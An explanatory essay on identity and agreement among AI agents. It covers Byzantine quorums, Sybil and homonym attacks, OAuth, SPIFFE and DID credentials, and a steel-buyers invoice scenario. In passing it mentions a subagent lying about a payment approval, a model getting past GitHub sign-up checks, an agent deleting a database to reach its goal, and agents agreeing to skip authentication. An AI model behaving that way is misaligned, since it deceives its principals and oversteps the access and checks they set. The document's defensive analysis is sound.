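Castro and Liskov designed their protocol, PBFT, so that delays can stop it from deciding but cannot make honest servers reach conflicting decisions. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, the longer journal account from 2002, derives the number of servers it needs. Out of n servers, f may never answer, so the protocol has to act on n − f answers. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f servers. The silent servers may be honest but slow, so all f liars could be in the overlap, leaving only n − 3f honest servers in common. As in the invoice vote, there must be at least one, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

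| Servers | Liars survived | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Honest servers in that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | At least 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | At least 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | At least 1 |

A fifth or sixth server adds messages but no protection against a second liar.

A quorum rule alone left B and C waiting for ever on a two-two split. PBFT avoids this by having the servers vote on a proposal instead of on their own preferences. With four servers, it works like this:

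1. One server, the primary, gives a request the next number in the sequence and sends this proposal to the others.
2. Each of the others checks that it has not accepted a different request with that number. If it has not, it announces its acceptance to everyone.
3. A server that sees three of the four supporting the same proposal, counting the primary and itself, announces that it is ready to commit.
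4. A server that sees three such announcements carries out the request, once it has carried out all the earlier ones.

If the primary stalls or sends conflicting proposals, the other servers time out and switch to a new primary. The new primary first collects reports from a quorum so it doesn't overturn a request that some honest server has already carried out. Step 4 ensures that enough servers know about the request for this to work.

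The steel buyers could use PBFT to record their votes. Each vote would be a request, and every honest agent would read the same votes in the same order. They would all see a second, contradictory vote from D, and they could agree in advance to ignore it.

The limit of f applies to simultaneous faults. The 2002 version restores each server to a clean state at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. It can therefore survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the servers fail within the same short period. It assumes that faults are largely independent, which may not be true of agents that share a model.

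### One stolen name or one extra identity

Suppose four agents need three matching votes, and D has copied C's private key. A wants to pay and B wants to hold. D sends A two votes to pay, one in its own name and one in C's. With its own vote, A has three and pays. D also sends B two votes to hold, in the same two names, and B holds. Any two quorums of three must share at least two of the four agents, here C and D, but D can send messages under both names. If C's real vote also arrives, A or B will see contradictory votes in C's name with valid signatures and may conclude that C is lying.

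One of the four agents, D, is a liar that can also send messages under C's name. *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* (2012) proves that if messages arrive on time but are not signed, agreement is possible if and only if there are more than 2f + k names, where f is the number of liars and k is the number of names they can use. D can use two names, its own and C's, so five names are enough. If the agents sign their messages, there must be more than f + k names, so four are enough. Counting C as a second liar would raise the number of agents needed to seven, which is more than necessary because D can add messages under C's name but cannot remove the ones that C sends.

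Now suppose D has only its own key but registers a second agent, E, so that it controls two of the five names. No quorum size then prevents both conflicting decisions and blocked ones. With a quorum of three, D and E can join A to pay, while D also joins B and C to hold. A quorum of four prevents this, because any two groups of four out of five share at least three members, and D controls only two. But D and E can then block every decision by staying silent, because the three honest agents are too few to form a quorum.

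Tolerating two liars takes seven agents with a quorum of five, so the firms would have to find two more honest agents to make up for E. Each further dishonest identity would require another two. To withstand s dishonest identities, the network needs at least 2s + 1 honest agents.

### Douceur's result on extra identities

The obvious defence is to check that each new name belongs to a different party. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether strangers on a network can do this without a trusted authority. The paper assumes favourable conditions, in which every honest message arrives, nobody can block the network and everyone can use public-key cryptography.

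One party can show that it is distinct from another only if the two together do something that neither could do alone. A might send every newcomer a puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve, and accept only those who answer within the minute. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

- If D has ten times the computing power of the weakest machine that A is willing to accept, D can pass as ten agents.
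- If A tests newcomers at different times, D can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same computer for each test.
- If A accepts anyone whom q existing members vouch for, then q liars working together can bring in as many invented members as they like.
- If the honest members don't hold their tests at the same time, a liar with a single weak machine can still gain several identities. With 30 honest members and five vouchers required, it can get six, by presenting a different name to each group of five.

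A network that tolerates a given share of dishonest identities therefore tolerates a smaller share of dishonest parties. If each dishonest party can obtain four identities, a limit of one third falls to one twelfth.

These limits are proved, but Douceur's broader conclusion is partly a practical judgement. Without an authority, a network can resist Sybil attacks only if everyone has nearly the same resources, everyone tests all newcomers at the same moment and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of liars. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They look no more realistic for AI agents, some of which run on laptops and others in data centres. Sign-up checks that test each account when it is opened, like those Mythos 5 got past on GitHub, also don't test all newcomers at once.

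The result matters much less to the four steel buyers, because they knew each other before they connected their agents and can write four public keys into a contract. It applies fully to an open registry, where an orchestrator may hire agents previously unknown to it.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a trusted authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, that Douceur offers no way to do this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check. The authority also has to discover and revoke stolen identities. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly, for example by using internet addresses or domain names as identities. Douceur warns that changing such a system can unintentionally remove the protection. Unique domain names also don't guarantee one identity per party, since one company can own hundreds.

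### Agents that share a name

The opposite problem arises when several honest agents share one identity, as when firm C gave the same token to its purchasing agent and its reporting program. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues calculated how many different names a network needs to reach Byzantine agreement in *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (2013), a journal version of work from 2011. In their model, n agents share ℓ names. The recipient of a message sees the sender's name but can't tell which of the agents with that name sent it, and a lying agent can use only its own name.

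If messages arrive on time, agents can reach agreement despite f faulty ones if and only if there are at least 3f + 1 different names, however many agents share them. Agents that share a name can act together as a single participant. If any of them is faulty, the whole group counts as faulty, so at most f groups are faulty and more than two thirds remain sound.

Without a dependable deadline for message delivery, n agents, of which up to f may lie, can agree only if they have more than (n + 3f)/2 names. The number of names needed therefore grows with the number of agents. Four agents with four names and one liar can agree, because (4 + 3)/2 is 3.5. If a fifth, honest agent joins and shares one of the names, agreement becomes impossible, because the agents now need more than four names.

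The invoice network shows how an honest agent can do such harm. Firm B adds a second agent, which uses the same credential as its first. Everyone knows that there are five agents and four names, but not which name has two holders. D is the liar, and the attack runs as follows:

1. A and B's first agent want to pay. C and B's second agent want to hold. Messages between the two pairs are slow.
2. D sends A and B's first agent two sets of messages in favour of paying, as if two agents shared the name D.
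3. They seem to have heard from four of the five agents: A, B and two Ds. Only C is missing, and it might have crashed, so they cannot wait for it. They pay.
4. D does the same to the other pair in favour of holding. They seem to have heard from B, C and two Ds, with only A missing, so they hold.

D could not have done this if each of the five agents had its own name. A would have heard from only three agents, namely itself, B's first agent and D. Since at most one agent can be faulty, A would have known that at least one of the two missing agents was honest, and would have waited for another answer.

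The number of names required rises steadily with the number of agents. With one liar, ten agents need seven names and a hundred agents need 52. If messages were guaranteed to arrive on time, four names would be enough in both cases.

Delporte-Gallet and colleagues found one way to reduce these numbers. If a liar can send each recipient only one message per round, and recipients can count identical messages, then f + 1 names are enough even without a dependable deadline, though n must still be greater than 3f. They consider the one-message limit reasonable where the faults are ordinary malfunctions. Against a deliberate attacker, something would have to enforce the limit, and a server can do so only if it can already tell apart agents that use the same name.

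## The view that existing identity standards can be extended to agents

Firm B's two agents caused trouble because they shared a credential. Companies already know how to give every program its own credential, and many identity specialists think agents need little more than that. They argue that most attacks on agents exploit old mistakes, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, and that the remedies have been used for years.

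The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken up this approach at its cybersecurity centre. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project there to apply existing standards to agents. They listed OAuth, which lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own identities. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

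### Old mistakes in new software

In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, set out the argument in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They write that people now commonly give an agent their own login details so it can access data, applications and services. The agent can then do whatever its user can, and the logs record its actions as the user's.

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email as one of the partners while researching a merger, and that agents at some insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These accounts come from the foundation's members, and the response does not estimate how common the practice is.

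Fisher and Galluzzo also criticise long-lived keys, though they say these are often the fastest way to get a trial version of an agent running. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and developers often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. Members of the OpenID group have seen agents use tokens that last four months, although the group thinks most tokens should expire within minutes.

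Broad access makes both problems worse. A clerk with permission to delete the invoice database will probably never do so. An agent works faster and tries more routes to its goal, so it might delete the database to remove a duplicate invoice.

This evidence is better support for the claim that companies misuse credentials than for the claim that existing standards will prevent the misuse. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, so the developers who chose API keys had an alternative. The OpenID group partly blames deadlines, since identity teams report getting only days to connect an agent. It adds that companies sometimes have no choice, since in March 2026 most direct access to language models from OpenAI and Anthropic still required an API key.

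Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, treat an agent as a workload, meaning a program running for a particular purpose. "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch," Pieter Kasselman told WIMSE, the working group on workload identity, in June, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, adds that the existing toolkit took most of two decades to build. A new protocol for agents would start without the testing that toolkit has had.

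### One payment, step by step

Suppose firm C's finance director wants agent C to pay the firm's $12,000 share of invoice 7731. The payment goes through firm C's own payment server, so everything happens inside one trust domain.

1. **Identity.** When agent C starts, it asks SPIRE, the main software for SPIFFE, for an identity. SPIRE checks facts about the program, such as which user account launched it, against an entry that an administrator wrote earlier. If they match, it issues a certificate and a signed token, both in the name `spiffe://firm-c.example/purchasing-agent`. These typically expire within an hour, and SPIRE renews them automatically.
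2. **Approval.** The director signs in and approves the payment. Firm C's authorization server, which issues its access tokens, gives agent C a token that records the approval. A field called `may_act` can name agent C as the software that may act for the director.
3. **Proof of possession.** Agent C connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS, a form of web encryption in which both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold its private key.
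4. **Exchange.** Agent C sends the director's token and its own identity token, and asks for a new token to use at the payment server. The authorization server checks both against firm C's policy and issues one.
5. **Payment.** Agent C connects to the payment server, proves again that it holds its key, and presents the new token.

A SPIFFE name starts with the trust domain, here `firm-c.example`, followed by a path that identifies the program within that domain (*A2A-Auth*, 2026).

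Step 4 follows OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020. The authorization server signs the new token, whose main fields might be:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Firm C's authorization server | Identifies the issuer |
| `sub` | The finance director | Names the principal |
| `act` | Agent C's SPIFFE name | Names the agent acting for the principal |
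| `aud` | Firm C's payment server | Makes the token useless at other servers |
| `authorization_details` | Pay invoice 7731, up to $12,000 | Limits what the agent may do |
| `exp` | Five minutes after issue | Sets the expiry time |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of agent C's certificate | Ties the token to agent C's key |

The `act` field makes this delegation. If the token named only the director, agent C would be impersonating the director, and the payment server could not tell them apart. Because the token names both, the server can refuse the agent a payment that it would allow the director to make in person. Its log will also record that the agent made the payment and on whose authority. RFC 8693 permits both kinds of token, so firm C has to configure its server to issue delegation tokens. The firm must also set a policy that makes the new token narrower than the old one, because the standard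 leaves that to the server.

The `cnf` field protects against the use of stolen tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares a bearer token to cash, which anyone can spend. If rogue agent D copies agent C's new token, D will be unable to prove to the payment server that it holds C's private key, as the server requires.

Mutual TLS proves possession only to the machine at the other end of the connection. Many companies put a proxy in front of their servers, so the encrypted connection ends at the proxy. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, avoids this problem by putting the proof inside the request. For every request, the agent signs a short statement that contains the server's address, the time, a number it has not used before and a fingerprint of the access token. A thief who copies one of these statements cannot use it for a different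 request, and a server that remembers recent numbers can refuse a repeat.

These checks would also stop the subagent that falsely told A that the finance director had approved a payment, provided the subagent had to make the payment itself through firm C's server. The server would require a token with the director's name in `sub`, which the subagent could not produce.

Access is harder to control in longer chains. If agent C passes work to a subagent, the subagent can exchange the token again, and the new `act` field will list the subagent with agent C nested beneath it. RFC 8693 requires servers to base access decisions on the current agent only. An investigator can use the earlier names afterwards, but a server that follows the standard will not refuse a payment on the grounds that an untrustworthy agent handled the request two steps earlier.

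Agents in a chain can also distort a request as they reword it. Transaction tokens, which the IETF's OAuth working group has been developing, are meant to preserve the original. A service at the edge of firm C's systems obtains a signed token that fixes details such as the director's name, the invoice number and the amount, and every program in the chain passes it along. If a subagent's summary turns $12,000 into $48,000, the payment server can detect the discrepancy. The OpenID Foundation cautioned in March that few systems had implemented transaction tokens.

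SPIRE normally gives every copy of a program the same name, which leaves a gap that matters for voting. If firm B runs two copies of one agent under a single entry, they again share an identity. Firm B can prevent this by registering each copy separately. The OAuth group discussed the distinction between a single running copy and the whole class in June 2026, and the IETF (2026) meeting notes list a separate identifier for each.

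### How a provider signs an Agent Card

Tokens protect requests, but A must first decide where to send its request, and for that it reads an Agent Card. A2A uses an existing standard, JSON Web Signature, to sign cards:

1. The provider puts the card into canonical form, leaving out any earlier signature.
2. It writes a short header that states the signing algorithm and the ID of the signing key.
3. It encodes the header and the card, joins them and signs the result with its private key.
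4. It attaches the header and signature to the card and publishes it.
5. The client rebuilds the same text from the card it receives, finds the public key and checks the signature.

The signature covers the header as well as the card, so an attacker cannot change the stated algorithm or key ID without breaking it.

Whether a signature protects the client depends on where the client finds the key. If the client follows a link in the signature header, D can supply its own key. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for agents' access tokens, prevents this for its own tokens by requiring the server to use only keys that it has on file for the issuer, never a key or link that arrives with the token. A client can apply the same rule to Agent Cards today, though A2A does not require it.

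A2A also leaves signing optional. If A accepts unsigned cards, D can alter C's signed card and delete the signature, and A will see an ordinary unsigned card. A therefore needs its own rule that cards from C must be signed. At the IETF in July, someone likewise asked whether an attacker could strip the optional signatures from web messages under a draft standard. Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the draft, answered that this was for each deployment to configure.

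Optional security features tend to go unused, and the OpenID group says that developers usually distribute information about agents informally and without signatures. Signing an agent card takes a provider little effort, so a stricter version of A2A could reasonably require it.

### How far the standards have got

Anyone can publish an Internet-Draft with the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. If a working group adopts a draft, the group has agreed to work on the text but has not approved it. A finished specification receives an RFC number. The tools for agent identity are at very different stages:

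| Specification | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 (RFC 6749) | Grants applications limited access | Finished in 2012 |
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Swaps one token for another | Finished in 2020 |
| Mutual TLS for OAuth (RFC 8705) | Ties a token to a certificate | Finished in 2020 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to a key | Finished in 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Names programs and gives them credentials | Published outside the IETF and in use |
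| WIMSE workload credentials | Standardises credentials tied to a program's key | Adopted draft, in final group review in July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Carry a request's details along a chain | OAuth group draft, in development in March 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company login open access to outside services | Adopted draft, revised in October 2026 |
| AIMS | Explains how to combine these tools for agents | Adopted draft |
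| Workload Authorization Grant | Lets a service accept agents it has not seen before | Individual proposal, revised in November 2026 |

AIMS is the closest thing to an official IETF position on agent identity. It began as an individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. Several engineers supported it at the WIMSE group's July meeting, but one objected that it confused definitions, and another asked whether agents and workloads should be kept apart. The group had adopted it by early September. The draft defines no protocol of its own. It specifies which existing standards to use for naming an agent, proving its identity and handling delegation, so two companies could both follow it and still build incompatible systems.

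The Workload Authorization Grant would change more. Its lead editor, Paul Carleton, works at Anthropic, and Nick Steele works at OpenAI, although the authors stress that the draft does not represent their employers' plans. They start from the problem that a company may create a new agent for every chat channel or software project, and nobody has time to register each one with every service it uses, so all the agents end up sharing one credential.

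Under the proposal, an administrator at the service registers the agents' platform once and records its public keys. The platform gives each agent an ID that is never reused. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing that ID, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token. The draft's sample statement expires after five minutes. The service accepts the agent even if the agent has never connected to it before.

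The draft also allows each agent a nickname but forbids using it for access decisions, because a nickname can imitate another agent or a person. That rule would have protected Ash from the researcher who changed a display name to "Chris".

Carleton and colleagues published their latest revision on 2 November, shortly before the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. It leaves open how to record who owns an agent, whether an agent must prove possession of a key, and whether a server must reject a statement it has already accepted. Until they settle whether agents must prove possession of a key, the statement remains a bearer credential that anyone who steals it can use before it expires.

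IETF 127 was also the target date for finishing the WIMSE credentials draft. The group is far behind its original schedule. Its charter, reproduced in Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, lists March 2025 as the deadline for submitting a token to secure chains of requests between programs. Meanwhile, other proposals keep arriving. When the OAuth group sorted the drafts about agents in June, it counted seven on delegation alone and wondered whether it was too early to combine them.

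A single company can therefore build the payment example today using finished standards. The standards still in draft mostly concern agents that work across company boundaries, which is where the steel buyers need help.

### Agents from other firms

Critics object that these tools need an administrator to register each agent and an authority that both sides trust. Firm C's payment server had both, but Agent A, which belongs to another firm, has neither when a vote arrives from C. Booth and colleagues concede this by leaving external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first effort. Transaction tokens also work mostly within one trust domain, as Carleton pointed out in July, although other engineers have proposed extending them.

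Defenders reply that firms can link their trust domains. Each of the four steel buyers could record the public keys of the other three, which makes twelve entries in all. A hundred firms would need 9,900. The OpenID Foundation recommends a shared authority for larger groups, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build it:

1. Firm C publishes a signed description of itself, including its keys.
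2. An industry body that knows firm C signs a statement confirming those keys.
3. Agent A already has the industry body's key, so it can check the statement and then firm C's description.

In this arrangement, each firm needs to record only the industry body's key. If any step fails, A should refuse the connection rather than fall back on an old list of keys.

A commenter from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argues on the NIST post that this hides how much trust is required. When A accepts an agent from firm C, it also relies on firm C's staff, computers and key management, and these dependencies add up as more firms join. Carleton and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. Their proposal lets a platform create new agents without asking the service, so they suggest that the service cap the number. Without a cap, D's owner could create as many voters as it liked.

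The steel buyers can easily count one vote per firm, however many agents each firm runs, because the tokens show which firm issued them. A larger network can do the same only if the authority makes sure that D's owner has not registered five firms. This is the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, and no token format can do its checks.

The Workload Authorization Grant also covers only agents that act on their own behalf. It would let A verify that a message came from firm C's agent, but not that firm C's finance director had approved its contents. The grant is meant to work alongside standards for delegation, and the companies would have to combine them.

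### Agents that belong to consumers

NIST admits that the case is harder when a person runs an agent on a home laptop, with no IT department to register it. A shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the bank may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, known for its work on passwordless login, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but Fisher and Galluzzo say this work is in its early phases.

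*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is working on a way for automated programs to use cryptography to identify themselves to websites. That would help a shop recognise a known company's agent, but it would not by itself show which customer had sent the agent or what the customer had allowed it to buy.

At the WIMSE meeting in July, one participant doubted that every agent counts as a workload, and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would qualify. The question matters because SPIRE needs a machine that somebody manages, and it can check little about a program on a stranger's laptop. The OpenID group suggests that households could run a small version of its system, with signed files and short-lived credentials, but gives no example of one that does. Fisher and Galluzzo are probably right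 that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one, and nobody has yet built such a method for consumer agents.

### Agents under an attacker's control

If an attacker takes over agent C after it has received its token, every check in the payment example still succeeds. A reader of the NIST post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

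Supporters of existing standards mostly accept this and aim to limit the damage. The hijacked agent's token lets it pay one invoice, up to $12,000, within five minutes. It cannot pay a different supplier or open the firm's email. A long-lived API key with full access to the payment system would let the attacker empty the account.

The OpenID Foundation proposes adding a gateway, an ordinary program that sits between the agent and its tools and issues a fresh token for each operation. An attacker who fools the language model still has to get past the gateway, which follows fixed rules and is not affected by persuasive text. The foundation also wants companies to be able to revoke one agent's identity immediately without locking out its user. Both measures make sense, but revocation only helps after someone notices the problem.

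Narrow permissions work only if the agent cannot get around them. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten password. Giving an agent a five-minute token adds very little protection if the company has left an old API key in a shared file.

Asking a person to approve each step also has limits, because an agent may make hundreds of requests in a session, and people who see that many prompts start to click "allow" without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. They see more promise in having a user approve a plan in advance.

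None of this helps much when the agent has permission to perform the harmful act. Agent C must be able to vote either "pay" or "hold", so limiting its permissions can't stop it from sending one vote to A and the other to B. The firms still need an agreement protocol to protect against that.

The OpenID group also points out that two agents running on the same model can behave very differently because they have different instructions, and that existing standards have no way to record this. When the researcher edited Ash's "constitution", Ash's behaviour changed, but a SPIFFE name for Ash would have stayed the same. The group thinks that an agent's identity should include its instructions as well as its software. It leaves open whether an agent should receive a new identity each time someone updates it.

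## The view that agents need a new identity layer

The OpenID group left open whether an update should give an agent a new identity. This question hardly arises for people, because an employee who receives new instructions is still the same employee. Some researchers conclude from such differences that agents need their own identity system.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that this system must be "designed from first principles". A human login is ultimately tied to a living body, which persists from day to day and exists only once. An agent has no equivalent. Anyone who has its files can copy it in seconds. Its behavior may change with its instructions or the conversation, and even the same prompt can lead to different actions. Many agents also keep no memory between tasks.

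Agents also create subagents, which may call on further agents. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, three or four steps down such a chain, which person authorized which agent to do what. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a central registrar suits agents badly, because agents can appear, multiply and disappear at machine speed on platforms that don't trust each other.

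The case for a new identity layer rests more on how easily agents can be copied and how often they may have to deal with strangers than on their lack of bodies or their unpredictable behaviour. Engineers built SPIFFE for programs, which have no bodies either, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate it the most mature way to authenticate an agent. People can also behave unpredictably, and a staff badge doesn't show what its wearer will do.

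### One credential, hundreds of copies

An attacker may copy agent C's files, including its private key, to another machine. The replica can then answer agent A's challenges as well as the original can, so A can't tell which of the two it is talking to.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies of an agent could present one credential at once to inflate their numbers in a vote or a reputation system. This works only if the system counts connections or messages. If the steel buyers count one vote per credential, 300 copies of agent C still have one vote. But even a single copy can send votes that contradict the real C's.

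Many companies make an agent's identity easier to copy by having agents share credentials. In a survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% used shared API keys for them.

The remedy is instance binding, which ties a credential to one running copy of an agent. A fingerprint of the model does not achieve this because, as Ramil and colleagues note, all agents built from the same release of a model share it. The agent needs a key that cannot be copied along with it.

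### How the new credentials work

Most proposals for a new layer combine two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner creates and controls without opening an account with an identity provider. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply both to AI agents. In their system, agent C would get its identity like this:

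1. **Creating the keys.** Firm C generates two key pairs. It keeps the administrative private key, which controls the DID, and gives agent C the operational private key for everyday signing.
2. **Publishing the name.** Firm C registers the DID on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can then look up the DID document, which contains both public keys and the address where agent C takes messages.
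3. **Vouching.** Agent C asks an issuer, perhaps a steel industry body, to confirm facts about it. The issuer checks that firm C really runs the agent, sends test queries to its tools and measures its abilities on standard benchmarks. To confirm which model the agent uses, it looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text the model writes.
4. **Issuing the credential.** The issuer signs the facts it has confirmed. Agent C keeps the signed credential and shows it to other agents when they ask.

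The two key pairs limit the damage from a theft. Someone who steals the operational key can pose as agent C, but firm C can use the administrative key to replace the stolen key.

Only the creation of the name is decentralized. Agent A still has to decide whose credentials to believe, and in AgentDID each verifier keeps a list of trusted issuers. An issuer uses a trusted registry or firm C's web domain to establish that the firm runs the agent. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that DID systems also need authorities to coordinate their registries and revocation lists.

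The practical gain is that firm C can move agent C to another cloud company and keep the agent's name and credentials. The four steel buyers already know each other, so they would gain little else.

### A challenge to identity and current state

A credential may be months old by the time another agent sees it. AgentDID therefore also checks whether the agent is working properly now. When A meets C:

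1. A sends C a fresh random number.
2. C puts the number together with its credentials, signs the package with its operational key and sends it back.
3. A looks up C's DID on the ledger, finds the public key, and checks the signature and the number.
4. A checks that each credential comes from an issuer on its list, describes this agent and has not expired.
5. A sets C a small test. In the example that Xu and colleagues give, C must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another, all within a time limit. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
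6. If the task depends on an earlier conversation, A and C each compute a hash of that conversation. C signs its hash, and A compares the two.

A can check the hash of the test text exactly. It uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer fits what the tools returned.

Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an honest verifier to accept a forged identity or a false state, even if the attacker controls the network and any number of other agents. The proof assumes that the signatures, hashes, credentials and watermark are secure, that firm C and the issuer are honest, and that an impostor doesn't have agent C's operational key. A would accept a replica with a copy of that key, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

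The proof is less convincing about state. It treats a false conversation hash as a forged signature, but a hijacked agent has its own key and can sign anything. It could send the correct hash of its conversation with A while following secret instructions from an attacker. It could also forward the test to a more capable agent and return that agent's answer. The checks are better suited to finding accidental faults, such as a broken tool or a restart that wiped the agent's memory.

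### What the ledger costs

Xu and colleagues registered 100 DIDs on an Ethereum test network. Each took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at typical prices on the main network. Registration happens once, but each new encounter also takes time:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Checking identity and credentials | About 6.5 seconds |
| Test task | About the same |
| Comparing conversation hashes | Under 1 second |
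| Whole procedure | About 13.5 seconds |

The total hardly changed as the number of pairs checking each other at once rose from one to 50. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks a second. That is encouraging, but 50 pairs is a small test for a system that Xu and colleagues propose for "millions of AI agents".

A wait of 13.5 seconds is acceptable before a $12,000 payment but not before every message. Most of the wait comes from ledger queries and language model calls, not from the credentials. A prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) checked 1,200 credentials in an average of 58.6 milliseconds, and each additional level of delegation added about 14 milliseconds. The prototype used a ledger for only some of the checks, and the agents did not have to pass a test.

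Verifiers can save time by caching recent answers from the ledger, but they may then miss a revocation. Ramil and colleagues suggest caching answers only briefly and having the registry send a notice whenever someone revokes a credential.

A language model should not run these procedures itself. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a trial in which agents built on GPT-4.1 nearly always completed two of three security processes but often failed the third. Some did not retain data they had already received. In one case an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough, whereas ordinary software would have stopped.

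### Two designs from October 2026

AgentDID's credentials describe an agent in general. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), who work at the telecoms company Orange, propose credentials for a single task. For example, agent C might receive a credential to handle invoice 7731, which would expire when the job is done. A permissioned ledger, which only approved organisations can join, would hold the public keys and the list of revoked credentials. Besides encrypting the connection, agents would sign each message, so an agent relaying it could not alter it unnoticed.

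The Orange design can also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data meets a condition without revealing the data. Agent C could prove that a payment is within the limit for its task without disclosing the amount. But it could produce the same proof if the payment were for steel that never arrived. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious result can carry a valid proof as long as it follows the policy.

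Ramil and colleagues try to detect when someone has secretly replaced an agent's model. Their framework records the agent's keys, the person responsible for it and a hash of its model. Outsiders can't recheck the hash while the agent is running because the owner keeps the model secret, so the framework compares the agent's behaviour with its past record.

In one worked example, a trading agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The owner gets an alert if the response time differs from this by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers one. A replacement model that took 230 milliseconds would go unnoticed unless some other measure revealed it, while a slow network could cause a false alarm.

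Large trades must wait about 13 minutes, or 64 blocks (the batches in which a ledger records transactions), to give the owner time to act. A revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks, so it can take effect before the suspicious trade goes through.

Only AgentDID comes with measurements:

| Design | Main check beyond possession of a key | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | Test task and conversation hash | 13.5 seconds, measured with up to 50 pairs |
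| Orange | Task-limited credential, with an optional zero-knowledge proof | None |
| Ramil and colleagues | Comparison with past behaviour | Worked example only |

Budzyn and colleagues call their study "primarily theoretical". They expect proofs to be slow to generate and messages to grow as each agent adds its own proof. They also warn that a revoked agent might still connect before the ledger confirms the revocation.

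Both designs are closer to existing standards than the phrase "new identity layer" suggests. The Orange design uses SPIFFE certificates to vouch for its DIDs, and Ramil and colleagues say SPIFFE could work underneath their framework.

### When nobody has to vouch

Ramil and colleagues call one of their theorems "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but explain that it covers only impersonation. They rely on the ledger's registration fee to discourage people from creating many agents. At $0.88 per registration, D could register E, F, G and H for $3.52, which is trivial compared with a $48,000 invoice.

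A live system shows how little such fees may deter. ERC-8004 is an open registry that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its records on three blockchains up to the middle of May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
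| Agents with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182. The registry bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a second wallet. Each identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's ratings along with its name.

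These results support Douceur's conclusion that strangers need a trusted authority to tell separate parties apart. They provide less evidence about credentials from careful issuers. The ledger preserved what people wrote in it, but most of that was of little use for deciding whom to trust. ERC-8004 includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found that nobody had put it into use on these blockchains.

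### What hardware attestation can show

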